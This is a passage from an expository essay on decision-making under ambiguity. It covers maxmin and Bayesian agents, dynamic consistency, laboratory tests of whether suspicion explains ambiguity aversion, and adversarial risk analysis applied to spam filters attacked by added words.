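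The p cancels, so the bet is worth 5 cents at every bias, and a maxmin agent accepts it. But if she sees the toss before deciding, she knows which bet she has. The lowest value of either bet is −6 cents, so she refuses it and gets nothing. She would therefore pay up to 5 cents to decide without seeing the toss.

A Bayesian whose opinion of the biased coin doesn't depend on the fair one never pays to avoid looking. If she thinks the chance of heads is 0.4, for example, she refuses the heads bet and accepts the tails bet, which is worth 16 cents. Looking raises her average gain from 5 cents to 8.

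The example shows that a maxmin agent can make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything about the biased coin. She doesn't end up with a certain loss, since refusing leaves her with what she had. The example also doesn't show that she is wrong to refuse a single bet when there was no fair coin and no earlier plan.

### The conflict in general

Theorists usually require two things of an agent who makes choices over time. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) defines both with decision trees. Dynamic consistency requires that, once she learns an event has occurred, she chooses what she would have chosen in advance for that case. Consequentialism requires her to ignore branches of the tree that did not occur, so what she would have won there does not affect her choice.

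An agent with the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls can't satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses between red and black. If it isn't yellow, she faces the same choice whether yellow would have paid $100 or nothing. Consequentialism therefore requires her to pick the same colour in both cases, and dynamic consistency requires her preferences in advance to match that pick. So she can prefer a bet on red to a bet on black only if she also prefers a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow, and most people don't. An agent who meets both requirements for everything she might learn satisfies the sure-thing principle.

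Suppose she updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red lies between 1/3 (if the urn has no yellow balls) and 1 (if it has no black ones), and the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. She therefore picks red, which fits her preference for red over black but reverses her preference for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's attack

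In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who accepts the usual choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd. In an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they judge rationality by a test that Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves had proposed: a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone has explained it to her.

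One of their examples, adapted to the urn of 90 balls, offers the agent two tickets. A free ticket pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow. The other ticket costs $1 and also pays $100 on yellow, but if the ball isn't yellow, she learns this and can then choose between red and black. She values every dollar equally. She plans to buy the $1 ticket and choose black, because the lowest expected value of a bet on black or yellow is $66.67, or $65.67 after paying for the ticket, compared with $33.33 for the free ticket. But if she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she chooses red. She therefore ends up with $1 less than the free ticket would have given her, whatever the colour of the ball.

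This result is stronger than the one about the fair coin, because she does worse in every state than she could have done. If she foresees her change of mind, she will avoid this by taking the free ticket. But foresight also makes her avoid information. She gets the bet worth $66.67 if she can choose a colour before hearing whether the ball is yellow, but the one worth $33.33 if she has to hear first, so she would pay up to about $33 not to hear before choosing.

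People sometimes have good reasons to restrict their own later choices. A player in a game may do it to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away her cigarettes because she can't argue herself out of a craving. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that neither reason applies here. There is no opponent to influence, and the agent's set of distributions is a model she made to help her think, so she can change it if it serves her badly. They suggest that the usual choices come from a habit that works well in ordinary life, where a used-car dealer or a rival bettor can often shift the odds, and that people also apply this habit to an urn nobody can tamper with. This is close to Soares's view that caution belongs in beliefs about adversaries.

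Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answered that these results are trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In his view, an agent who turns down free information is weighing the information's own value against the commitment she gains by not having it. In a sentence that Savochkin and colleagues quote, he wrote that a theorist can "pick any two out of three ingredients": full freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Sujoy Mukerji, one of the economists behind the smooth model, replied that people may reasonably want to act this way, and that the models explain economic behaviour whether or not people should act this way.

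Siniscalchi is right that giving up one of the three involves no contradiction. But an expected-utility maximiser doesn't have to give up either of the two requirements on choices over time, so the trade-off is a disadvantage of the rival rules. The coin and the ticket give some idea of how large that disadvantage is.

### Restricting the set of distributions

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found in 2003 that a maxmin agent can satisfy both requirements if we fix in advance what she will learn and her set of distributions has the right shape. Suppose she will learn which of two events, E₁ and E₂, has occurred. Her set has to consist of all the distributions

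α × p₁ + (1 − α) × p₂,

where α is any chance of E₁ that she allows, p₁ is any distribution she allows given E₁, and p₂ is any she allows given E₂. She must be able to combine the three parts freely. Epstein and Schneider call such a set rectangular.

If the agent will learn only whether the ball is red, her set for Ellsberg's urn is already rectangular, and she can keep the usual preferences. If she will instead learn whether the ball is yellow, the set isn't rectangular. The chance that the ball isn't yellow can be as low as 1/3, and so can the chance that it is red given that it isn't yellow. A rectangular set has to include the combination of these two, which makes the chance of red 1/9, as if the urn held 10 red balls, though she knows it holds 30.

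If she enlarges her set to include all such combinations, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red or yellow and 0 for black or yellow. She no longer has the usual preferences, so her plans are consistent, but only because she has discarded the one fact she knew about the urn.

The same repair makes her choices consistent for the coin of unknown bias, but she forgoes the 5 cents. A rectangular set includes a distribution in which that coin's chance of heads is 0.4 if the fair coin gives her the heads bet and 0.6 if it gives her the tails bet. Accepting in advance is then worth −6 cents, so she refuses both before and after the fair coin is tossed.

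Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't exclude some kinds of information because they cause problems for it. This is a fair complaint about the theory as general advice, but it is less serious for an economist building a model, who can choose what the people in it will learn.

The smooth rule also satisfies both requirements only under narrow conditions. Savochkin and colleagues prove that smooth preferences can do so if there is no ambiguity about which event will occur, or none about what follows it. Otherwise, the function φ must be exponential, as it is for multiplier preferences, and the agent's beliefs must meet a further condition.

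### Sticking to the plan

An agent can also keep her set unchanged and stick to her plan. She accepts the bet before the fair coin toss and stands by it afterwards. In doing so she gives up consequentialism, because her choice in one branch depends on what she would have won in another.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also criticise this. Suppose the agent can pay $30 in advance to add a $100 prize on yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, she then chooses between red and black, with $100 for the right colour. Paying and then choosing black has a lowest expected value of $66.67 − $30 = $36.67, compared with $33.33 for not paying and choosing red. She therefore pays, and if the ball isn't yellow, she chooses black. If the price had been $35, she would not have paid, and she would have chosen red. In both cases she chooses knowing that the ball isn't yellow, and her choice can't change what she has already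 paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this sensitivity to sunk costs, which economics teachers work hard to train out of students.

The label isn't quite fair. She would also choose black if someone had given her the yellow prize for free, so her choice depends on the prize, not on what she spent. But once she knows she can't win the prize, it is as irrelevant as the $30, and much of the objection still applies.

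Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a way for such an agent to revise her beliefs. She discards the distributions that would make her abandon her plan and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. In the example, she discards every urn with fewer than 15 black balls. Given that the ball isn't yellow, the chances of red and black then each lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so she is indifferent between them and willing to stick to black. If she hadn't paid, she would have kept those urns in her set, even though her evidence about the urn's contents would have been the same.

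It is hard to see these as beliefs in the ordinary sense. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that the procedure does not help the agent decide, because she needs the best plan before she can work out the beliefs that support it. A Bayesian, by contrast, can wait to see what happens and work out only the branch she is in, which can save an enormous amount of calculation when there are many branches.

### Whose tree it is

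Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict comes from a mistake about what the agent is planning for. Hill describes an investor in a drug company that is running trials. The new drug has a one in three chance of regular performance, and she doesn't know how the remaining probability divides between good and bad, so her problem has the same structure as Ellsberg's urn. In the standard argument, she will learn whether the performance is bad. But she may know only that trials are under way, and the company could instead report the full results, only whether the performance is good, or nothing.

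Suppose she thinks it may report nothing. The investment she chooses today is then a plan for two situations, one in which she hears that the drug isn't bad and one in which she hears nothing. She may prefer one investment in the first situation and another in the second. Whichever she prefers today matches her preference in one of the two situations, so she isn't inconsistent.

Hill proves that if the agent expects to learn exactly whether the performance is bad, dynamic consistency on her own tree gives her a rectangular set. She then doesn't have the usual preferences, so the standard argument doesn't apply to her. Hill also shows that such an agent turns down information only if getting it would mean losing other information she expected to receive.

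This is a good defence of people who answer a question about an urn without being told what they will learn. It is a weaker defence of the agent with the fair coin, who knows exactly what she will see and when. By Hill's standard, she must allow the chance of heads on the biased coin to depend on how the fair one lands. That is strange if the biased coin was made last year, long before the fair one is tossed. Hill has shown that consistent agents can be averse to ambiguity, but not that their beliefs are reasonable.

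### Agents who always follow through

Raiffa's bettor can also be fully consistent without restricting her set in advance, by carrying out every plan that was best beforehand, including plans that depend on a coin toss. Bade shows, in a draft marked as very preliminary, that nobody can tell such an agent's behaviour from a Bayesian's. This extends Kuzmics's use of the complete class theorem to agents who choose in stages, since an agent who always carries out her plan in effect makes one decision at the start.

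Bade doubts that we should require so much consistency. If the coin lands heads, the bettor has to prefer the bet on black to the smaller prize at even odds, even though she preferred the smaller prize before the toss and has learned nothing about the urn since. Bade therefore proposes "semi-consistency", which allows an agent to behave in ways that no Bayesian would. A semi-consistent agent carries out any plan that doesn't involve randomising, but the result of an independent coin toss never changes her preferences among such plans.

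The defender with one guard shows the harm this does. Her minimax policy was to draw lots and guard the large site with probability 3/4, which limits her expected loss to 3/4. Suppose she draws the small site. If she applies minimax again, she could lose 3 by guarding the small site but at most 1 by guarding the large one, so she moves the guard. She therefore always guards the large site, and her worst-case expected loss rises from 3/4 to 1. A Bayesian who is indifferent between the two sites can leave the guard where the lots put it.

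With several players, consistency leaves even less room for ambiguity. Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, considers games in which each player knows something about herself that the others don't, such as what a painting is worth to her in an auction. Ellis assumes that every combination of these private facts is possible, and that every player:

- satisfies dynamic consistency for what she herself will learn;
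- ignores what would have happened if she had learned something else;
- has the same attitude to uncertainty as the others before anyone learns anything.

The players then treat their uncertainty about one another as expected-utility maximisers do. For maxmin players, this is because each player's set of probability distributions must be rectangular with respect to what she will learn. They all start with the same set, so it must be rectangular for every player at once, which is possible only if it gives a single probability to each combination of private facts. The players can still be averse to ambiguity about matters that none of their private facts settle.

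Any two of the three conditions can hold without this result. According to Ellis, nearly all the work on auctions with ambiguity-averse bidders violates at least one of them. The third condition is the easiest to give up, because people with the same information may differ in how much they dislike ambiguity. Dynamic consistency may be the least realistic, because in an experiment Ellis cites, more subjects violated it than violated consequentialism.

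### When the opponent moves

None of these arguments involves a real adversary, but the change of plan makes more sense with one. Ozdenoren and Peck (*Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, 2008) and Grünwald and Halpern (*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, 2014) independently treated the agent's problem as a game against an opponent who picks the distribution. Grünwald and Halpern call this opponent a bookie. They compare a game in which the bookie picks before the agent learns anything with one in which he picks after both have learned the same information.

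In the case of the two coins, the bookie sets the chance of heads on the biased coin anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the fair coin decides which bet the agent has. The tree has these branches if she accepts:

| When the bookie moves | Fair coin gives the heads bet | Fair coin gives the tails bet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, choosing 0.4 | −6 | +16 | +5 |
| Before the toss, choosing 0.6 | +16 | −6 | +5 |
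| After the toss | −6 (he chooses 0.4) | −6 (he chooses 0.6) | −6 |

If the bookie moves before the toss, she should plan to accept and then do so. She learns nothing about which bias he chose from seeing that she has the heads bet, and refusing loses her 5 cents on average. If he moves after the toss, she should refuse, because he will weight the coin against whichever bet she has. In that game, her mistake was planning to accept. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is "no real inconsistency" once we are clear about which game the agent is playing. She seems inconsistent only because she plans for a bookie who moves early and then acts against one who moves late.

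In their example, the agent changes her mind whatever she sees. In concrete terms, she has to predict whether a hidden card is black or white, and she loses 1 if she is wrong. She knows that the card is black with probability 2/3. Before she predicts, a lamp shows red or green, but she doesn't know how its colour relates to the card. Her best plan before seeing the lamp is to predict black whichever colour it shows, which loses 1/3 on average. But once the lamp shows red, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, since red might appear only with white cards or only with black ones. She therefore tosses a coin to choose her prediction and expects to lose 1/2. She does the same if the lamp shows green.

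If the bookie had to fix the link between lamp and card beforehand, this change lowers her average payoff by 1/6. If he can choose after seeing the lamp, he can make the card white whenever she is sure to predict black, so the coin toss is her best reply. She is then better off without the lamp, because it helps him more than it helps her.

So an agent can have a good reason to refuse information, but it is narrower than the maxmin agent's reason for not looking at the fair coin. If the bookie moves after the toss, she gains nothing by not looking, because she still loses 6 cents on average if she accepts. Hiding the toss from him would restore the 5 cents, so she should be willing to pay up to that amount to do it. This is the ordinary kind of commitment in games, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept.

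Grünwald and Halpern prove that if an agent's set of distributions is rectangular, updating each distribution and then applying minimax is also a best plan against a bookie who moves early. To make her set rectangular, she has to add the distributions a bookie could produce by waiting to see what she learns. An agent who enlarges her set to be consistent therefore prepares for an opponent who moves late, even if she has no reason to expect one.

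Grünwald and Halpern point out that most agents don't face a bookie and only want to be ready for the worst. These agents still have to decide what the worst could be. If the biased coin had its bias before anyone tossed the fair one, a maxmin agent who refuses the bet after seeing the toss is guarding against something that can't happen.

A Bayesian can account for the timing in her beliefs. Suppose she assigns probability w to a bookie weighting the coin after the toss, and otherwise gives heads an even chance. Either bet is then worth 5(1 − w) − 6w cents to her, so she accepts if w is below 5/11, or about 45%. She learns nothing from the fair coin's toss about when the bookie moves, so she chooses the same way whether she looks or not.

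## Laboratory tests of suspicion as the source of caution

People who avoid bets with unknown odds may be expected-utility maximisers who suspect the person offering the bet. If so, their caution comes from their beliefs, as Soares claimed, and Ellsberg's urn gives no reason to adopt a new decision rule. Experimenters can test this by changing who fills the urn and what that person knows or stands to gain.

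Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and a subject thinks the experimenter may choose the mix of black and yellow after hearing her bet. She has credence s that he will do this and rig the mix against her. She thinks black and yellow are equally likely if he doesn't.

| Bet | Chance of winning if he is honest | If he rigs the urn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
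| Black | 1/3 | 0 | (1 − s)/3 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | (2 − s)/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Any s above zero gives her both of the usual preferences. The size of s determines how much she will pay for known odds. If she values every dollar equally and would accept a 10% smaller prize to bet on red instead of black, s must be at least 10%.

Kadane (1992) argued in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* that the choices described by both Allais and Ellsberg stop being paradoxes once the agent gives some probability to "strategic behavior by the person making the offers". A little suspicion is enough to explain the choices in Allais's bets. Bet C paid £1,000 for certain, while D paid £1,028 on average but could pay nothing. If the agent values every pound equally and thinks there is more than a 2.7% chance that someone has fixed the draw to pay her as little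 as possible, she prefers C to D. Her suspicion doesn't change her preference for B over A, because a fixed draw would make both worthless.

Bordley and Hazen (1991), in *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion*, described a suspicious agent more generally. She treats what she would receive in a state as evidence of how likely that state is, so if the prize for drawing black is large, she suspects that there are few black balls. They showed that such an agent can seem to follow either of two rival theories that economists use to explain violations of expected utility.

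The extreme case is s = 1. Hans Schneeweiss analysed Ellsberg's paradox as a game in 1968. In *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) draw on his analysis to warn experimenters that a subject who thinks she is in a zero-sum game against them should play maximin, which they may mistake for a dislike of unknown odds.

### Letting the subject choose the colour

If the subject is free to choose between black and yellow after the experimenter has filled the urn, he can't rig it against her unless he can predict her choice. If she chooses by tossing a coin, as Raiffa advised, her chance of winning is the same as with red.

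Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, let 272 students choose which colour to bet on for each of six envelopes. Each envelope held 36 slips of paper, of which between 9 and 14 were red and the rest green or blue in unknown proportion. A die roll decided which envelope counted, and students won $10 if a slip drawn from it was the colour they had chosen. The researchers called a student ambiguity averse if she bet on red when there were 11 or fewer red slips and kept betting on red as the number rose. Only 8.1% did this. About 60% chose like a Bayesian who thought green and blue equally likely.

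Another 132 students had to choose between red and a colour the experimenters named, which was blue in one round and green in the next. About 24% were averse in each round. Suspicion could explain this only if the averse students thought there was at least a 12% chance of rigging, since they preferred 11 red slips to an average of 12.5 blue ones.

The difference between 8% and 24% fits the suspicion hypothesis, but it has other possible causes. The second group made three choices in each round instead of six, so they had fewer opportunities to break the pattern that counted as aversion. A free choice of colour also improves the bet for a student who thinks there are more green slips than blue, because that student can bet on green. Only 19% of the second group were averse in both rounds, which suggests that some of the measured aversion was due to chance.

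Most of the 22 averse students in the first group bet on red even when only 9 of the 36 slips were red. Under any single opinion about the other 27 slips, at least one of green and blue has a 37.5% chance or better, against 25% for red, so mild suspicion can't explain their preference for red.

Charness and colleagues then let the students discuss the problem in pairs and choose again. When averse students talked with neutral ones, 9 averse students became neutral and 10 neutral students became averse. Talking to another student is a weak version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of regret after an explanation, but Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found something similar in 1974. According to Chen, 80% of their subjects still chose the known odds after reading advice about the paradox.

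### Open shuffling and random payment

Binmore and colleagues tried to remove suspicion by preparing the cards in front of their subjects. An experimenter counted out the red cards and the cards that were black or white, a machine shuffled them, and a subject turned over the winning card.

A computer varied the number of red cards to estimate two figures for each subject, r₁ and r₂. She is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black when the chance of red is r₁, and between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white" when it is r₂. The two figures are equal for a Bayesian who trusts the experimenter, and both are 1/3 if she also thinks black and white equally likely. For a maxmin agent who allows for every mix of black and white, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1/2. For a Bayesian who thinks there is a 20% chance of rigging, r₁ is about 0.29 and r₂ is 0.375.

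In about a third of the observations, both figures were close to 1/3, and hardly any observations fitted the maxmin agent. In the model that best matched the data, people start from equal chances for black and white and then make errors, towards the known odds 20% of the time and towards the unknown odds 10% of the time. This is a modest aversion to unknown odds.

Binmore and colleagues also rejected the Hurwicz criterion, except where its two weights are nearly equal. The criterion values a bet by a weighted average of its lowest and highest chances of winning. In this experiment, a suspicious Bayesian makes exactly the same choices as someone who follows the criterion with extra weight on the lowest chance, so the data also count against strong suspicion among these subjects, as we would expect if the open shuffling worked.

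The low level of aversion doesn't show that suspicion causes the higher levels in other experiments, because Binmore and colleagues had no comparison group whose suspicion they left alone. They also counted a subject as averse only if both figures indicated aversion. Judged by r₁ alone, 73% of the observations in the third version of their experiment fitted aversion, slightly more than the 60–70% that other experimenters commonly report. Briony Pulford varied suspicion directly in a 2009 experiment and, according to Binmore and colleagues, found significantly more aversion after drawing attention to the possibility of deceit.

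The method of payment may also lower the measured rates. Experimenters often ask for many choices and pay for one at random, which can give the subject a version of Raiffa's coin. Suppose she chooses between red and black in one task and between red and yellow in another, with the same urn for both, and a coin decides which task counts. If she picks black in the first and yellow in the second, her chance of winning is

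½ × p(black) + ½ × p(yellow) = ½ × 2/3 = 1/3.

When one of two tasks is chosen at random for payment, betting on black in one and yellow in the other gives the same chance of winning as betting on red twice, however the 60 balls divide. If black and yellow paid even slightly more, a maxmin agent would choose them, and the experimenter would record her as ambiguity-neutral. Like Raiffa's coin, the hedge fails if she judges each task separately or if the lottery between tasks comes first.

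In the third version of their experiment, Binmore and colleagues removed the choices between red and white so that subjects could no longer use the simplest hedge. The results were close to those of the second version, so hedging probably explains little of what they found.

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, used a stronger safeguard. On arrival, each of their 157 subjects drew a sealed envelope containing the one choice she would be paid for. This settled the lottery between tasks before she chose anything, so she could think about each choice as if it were the only one.

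These subjects also had little reason for suspicion. They picked their own colours, and another participant had chosen the bag's contents without knowing how they might affect anyone's pay. About a third were still ambiguity averse, although this cost them 5 cents on average, and 42% were neutral. Charness and colleagues found that only 8.1% were averse when subjects could choose their colour freely. Hedging could account for some of the gap, since they paid for one envelope at random, but a subject here also needed only two consistent choices to count as averse.

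Belief in an adversary is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of ambiguity aversion. The aversion it doesn't explain may still be irrational, since people may misunderstand the bet or apply a habit where it doesn't belong.

### Prizes that only the subject can rank

Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008) proposed in *Causes of ambiguity aversion* that people avoid unknown odds because they fear looking foolish. Others put a loss at known odds down to bad luck, but if someone loses at unknown odds, they may blame her for choosing the bet.

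To test this, Trautmann and colleagues offered 140 students one of two films on DVD. Most people had a clear favourite, but an observer couldn't guess which. Each student put a cross on one DVD and a circle on the other, drew a card from one of two stacks, and threw a die to find out which symbol on the card had won. Each card in one stack had three crosses and three circles, while each card in the other had six symbols in an unknown mix. Some students first told the experimenter which film they wanted, while others kept it to themselves. For some students, the card with unknown odds was 50 cents cheaper.

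| Share choosing the known odds | Same price | Unknown odds 50 cents cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter knows her favourite | 65% | 43% |
| Only she knows her favourite | 33% | 17% |

The aversion disappeared completely when nobody else knew what a student wanted. Suspicion might explain this, because rigging a draw against her requires knowing what she wants. But rigging was hardly possible in the other groups either, because the students assigned the symbols and threw the die themselves, and the experimenter gave away a DVD whatever happened. Suspicion can explain the 65% only if it is a habit that people keep even when they can see that nobody could cheat them.

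Trautmann and colleagues separated suspicion from embarrassment more clearly in another experiment, in which 41 students faced an imaginary choice between a known even chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16. Half of the students who answered anonymously chose the known odds, compared with 79% of those who first wrote down their names and email addresses in case a researcher wanted to ask about their choice. The choice was imaginary, so the experimenter couldn't save money by cheating, and suspicion doesn't explain the difference. But the groups were small, with only 22 and 19 students.

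A third experiment had 63 students bet in front of a small group. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about fear of other people's judgement said they would pay €2.91 more for the known odds than for the unknown ones, compared with €1.28 more for the rest. The two groups' actual choices differed much less, and that difference could easily have been due to chance.

If embarrassment causes the caution, the caution belongs in the utilities, as a redescription of the outcome. "Losing after a bet at unknown odds, in front of someone who knows I lost" is worse than simply losing. To estimate how much worse, suppose a student thinks she has an even chance with either card. If she pays 50 cents extra for the known odds to avoid embarrassment, which she would feel only if she lost, she must dislike it at least as much as losing €1. The redescription has empirical content, because Trautmann and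 colleagues predicted when the embarrassment would matter and then varied it. This is good evidence for Soares's general view, although it supports caution through utility rather than through suspicion.

### Who or what fills the urn

In 2015, Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets used a machine, which has no motive to cheat, to fill their urn. It was an irregular Galton box, a sloping board on which balls bounce off nails and fall into different bags. Volunteers had hammered in the nails without knowing what the box was for. Chen reports that most subjects were still ambiguity averse, at about the same rate as when a person had determined the odds. Chen objects that the instructions described the aim as making the bag unpredictable, which may have hinted that subjects should avoid it. The result is still strong evidence against suspicion as the main cause of their aversion.

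The results are different when other subjects fill the urn. In Chen's first experiment, 418 people in Zurich each sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to everyone else in their session. They could then bet on an ordinary coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent. Bets on symbols were more popular in 14 of 16 sessions. In a second experiment, the computer drew one of the other participants' symbols at random, and a correct bet won €4. People again preferred the unknown odds. In 2020, Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker also had fellow subjects fill the urn and found no ambiguity aversion.

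Chen's explanation is that people normally avoid bets against someone who knows more than they do, and here nobody did. But nobody knew the contents of Oechssler and Roomets's bags either. A simpler explanation is that people think they can guess what others will do. In Chen's first experiment, people tended to bet on the symbol they had sent, as though they expected others to think like them. They could be right, since in one session of the second experiment 18 of 30 people sent the same arrow, giving each of those 18 a 59% chance of winning by betting on it. Chen acknowledges that a subject who mildly dislikes unknown odds would accept them for an advantage like that.

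In 2019, Adam Dominiak and Peter Duersch varied the motive of the participant who fills the urn. In one version of their experiment, this participant receives the same payoff as the bettor, and in the other, this participant loses whatever the bettor wins. If suspicion causes the caution, bettors should be more cautious in the second version, whereas a simple dislike of unknown odds should make them equally cautious in both. Chen worries that when the payoffs match, subjects may guess which choice the experimenters hope to see.

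The suspicion hypothesis also has difficulty explaining choices about losses. If a subject loses $100 when a black ball is drawn, a dishonest experimenter would fill the urn with black balls. A suspicious subject should therefore prefer the known odds for losses as well as for gains. But Binmore and colleagues note that in some studies most people prefer the unknown odds when they could lose money.

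Some ambiguity aversion may just be difficulty with complicated bets. In 2007, Yoram Halevy compared an ambiguous urn with a two-stage lottery with known odds. According to Chen, subjects who were neutral about ambiguity could usually work out the overall chance of winning the lottery, while those who weren't neutral almost never could. Subjects also marked down the two-stage lottery about as much as the ambiguous urn. A dislike of unknown odds can't explain why they marked down a lottery whose odds they knew.

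### What averse subjects do after learning something

Bleichrodt and colleagues also tested whether subjects keep to their plans. A second bag held 100 odd-numbered cards and 100 even-numbered ones. Each hundred had 33 red cards and the same unknown mix of 67 blue and yellow ones. Another participant drew the winning card but kept it hidden. The subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card's number was odd and one to bet on if it was even.

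Betting on blue if the winning card is odd and yellow if it is even wins with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, since every card missing from the blues is an extra yellow. Betting on red in both cases wins with 66. An averse subject who sees this should choose one of the two plans that combine blue and yellow. But if she then hears that the winning card is odd, she holds a bet on blue at unknown odds, while red would give her a known 33% chance. She has the same reason to change her mind as the maxmin agent who sees how the fair coin lands.

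Of the 22 averse subjects who had combined blue and yellow, 17 switched to red and only 4 kept to their plan. Suspicion is a poor explanation for the switch, because the winning card was already out of the bag when they planned, and any single opinion about the mix gives at least one of blue and yellow a chance of 33.5% or more. They gave up very little by switching, though, and 17 people is a small sample.

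Of all 51 averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency, and 26% violated consequentialism by letting what might have happened affect their choice. Another 19 seemed to satisfy both requirements, but 18 of them had chosen red throughout, giving up the extra winning card. If we don't count such subjects as consistent planners, 17.6% of the averse subjects were dynamically consistent. In 2012, Dominiak, Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort found a similar figure, 14.5%, when they asked subjects to imagine receiving the information.

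Bleichrodt and colleagues didn't tell their subjects that a second choice was coming, so the experiment can't show whether people foresee their own changes of mind. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) examined this by classifying subjects by how they plan. More than half of all subjects didn't fit Bayesian updating. Among those who weren't neutral about ambiguity, most were "sophisticated", meaning they anticipated their later choices and planned around them. A few were naive and made plans they would abandon, and very few stuck to a plan they no longer liked.

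## Computer experiments with robust and ordinary agents

Laboratory subjects may be cautious for several reasons at once, and their choices don't show how well the caution serves them. The designer of a computer agent knows its beliefs, values and decision rule, so researchers can test several designs against the same disturbances and compare their losses. The results depend heavily on who chooses the disturbances. An agent built to withstand the worst disturbance in some set has to do well when its designer tests it on that disturbance, so such a test can only measure the size of its advantage.

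### Working out what an attacker will do

A Bayesian who faces an attacker needs a prior over his moves. In 2009, David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks published adversarial risk analysis, a method for calculating one. It puts into practice Kadane and Larkey's advice to treat an opponent's move as an uncertain event, and Wang used it for the convoy commander. The defender with one guard would apply it like this:

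1. She writes down the attacker's own decision problem. The large site is worth R times as much to him as the small one, he gains nothing if he meets the guard, and he thinks the guard is at the large site with probability g. He therefore strikes the large site if R(1 − g) is greater than g.
2. She doesn't know R or g, so she gives each a distribution. Suppose she thinks R is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5. She also thinks he expects her to protect her best asset, so she makes g equally likely to be anything from 0.7 to 1.
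3. She draws a value of R and a value of g at random, works out his best strike, and repeats this thousands of times.
4. She uses the frequency of strikes on the large site as her probability that he will strike it.

The frequency here is about 18%, which is below 25%, so she guards the small site and expects to lose 0.53. If she had no idea what he expects and let g range from 0 to 1, the frequency would be 73% and she would guard the large site. The simulation's accuracy depends on the distributions in the second step.

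The one for g is the hardest of these to choose, because it is her opinion of his opinion of what she will do. Myerson objected that this reasoning never ends, and the method doesn't end it. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) suggest continuing to higher levels of opinion until she has no more information, and using a vague distribution at that level.

### Spam filters under attack

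Naveiro and colleagues applied the method to email. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes how spammers misspell telltale words, replace them with synonyms, or add words common in legitimate mail. To see how a filter can allow for added words, suppose half of all mail is spam, and spammers add "meeting" to 90% of their messages that contain "prize" but not "meeting".

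| Words in the message | Share of spam before the change | Share of spam after it | Share of legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prize" without "meeting" | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| Both | 1% | 28% | 2% |

An ordinary filter trained on unaltered mail estimates a one in three chance that a message with both words is spam, and delivers it. A filter that accounts for the change estimates a 93% chance and blocks the message.

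In the experiment, Naveiro and colleagues used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each one contained. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence. Both filters learned from unaltered mail. A simulated spammer then added at most one word to each spam message in the test set, or at most two in later runs on three collections of mail.

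| Words added and collection | Ordinary filter: accuracy | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Attacker-aware filter: accuracy | Attacker-aware filter: spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one, UCI | 76.1% | 50.0% | 91.9% | 17.7% |
| Up to two, UCI | 72.4% | 60.1% | 90.4% | 18.7% |
| Up to two, Enron | 53.4% | 100% | 82.4% | 30.5% |
| Up to two, Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 100% | 95.8% | 5.7% |

A useless spam filter can have high accuracy when most mail is legitimate. Judging by the Ling-Spam figures, only about one message in six was spam, so delivering everything would have been right 83% of the time. The ordinary filter was less accurate than that, because it caught no spam and blocked some legitimate mail.

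Other ordinary classifiers of the period were also easy to fool. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tested one that used 76 features to sort programs into harmless software and three kinds of malware. Its accuracy was 69% on untouched programs, 53% when an attacker could disguise one feature, and 42% when he could disguise four. Small changes to images of handwritten digits cut another classifier, a neural network, from 99% accuracy to 62%. The attacker in the digit test had full knowledge of the network, which Gallego and colleagues consider a doubtful assumption in most security work. In tests described in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), adding or substituting words could still make filters useless, while splitting or disguising words had limited effects.

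More surprisingly, the attacker-aware filter did better on altered mail than the ordinary filter did on unaltered mail. In the one-word test, it wrongly blocked only 1.9% of legitimate mail, compared with about 7% for the ordinary filter. The made-up example suggests that it gained from the attack because it accounted for how spammers would alter their messages. If they alter nearly all of them, a message with "prize" alone is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have added "meeting".

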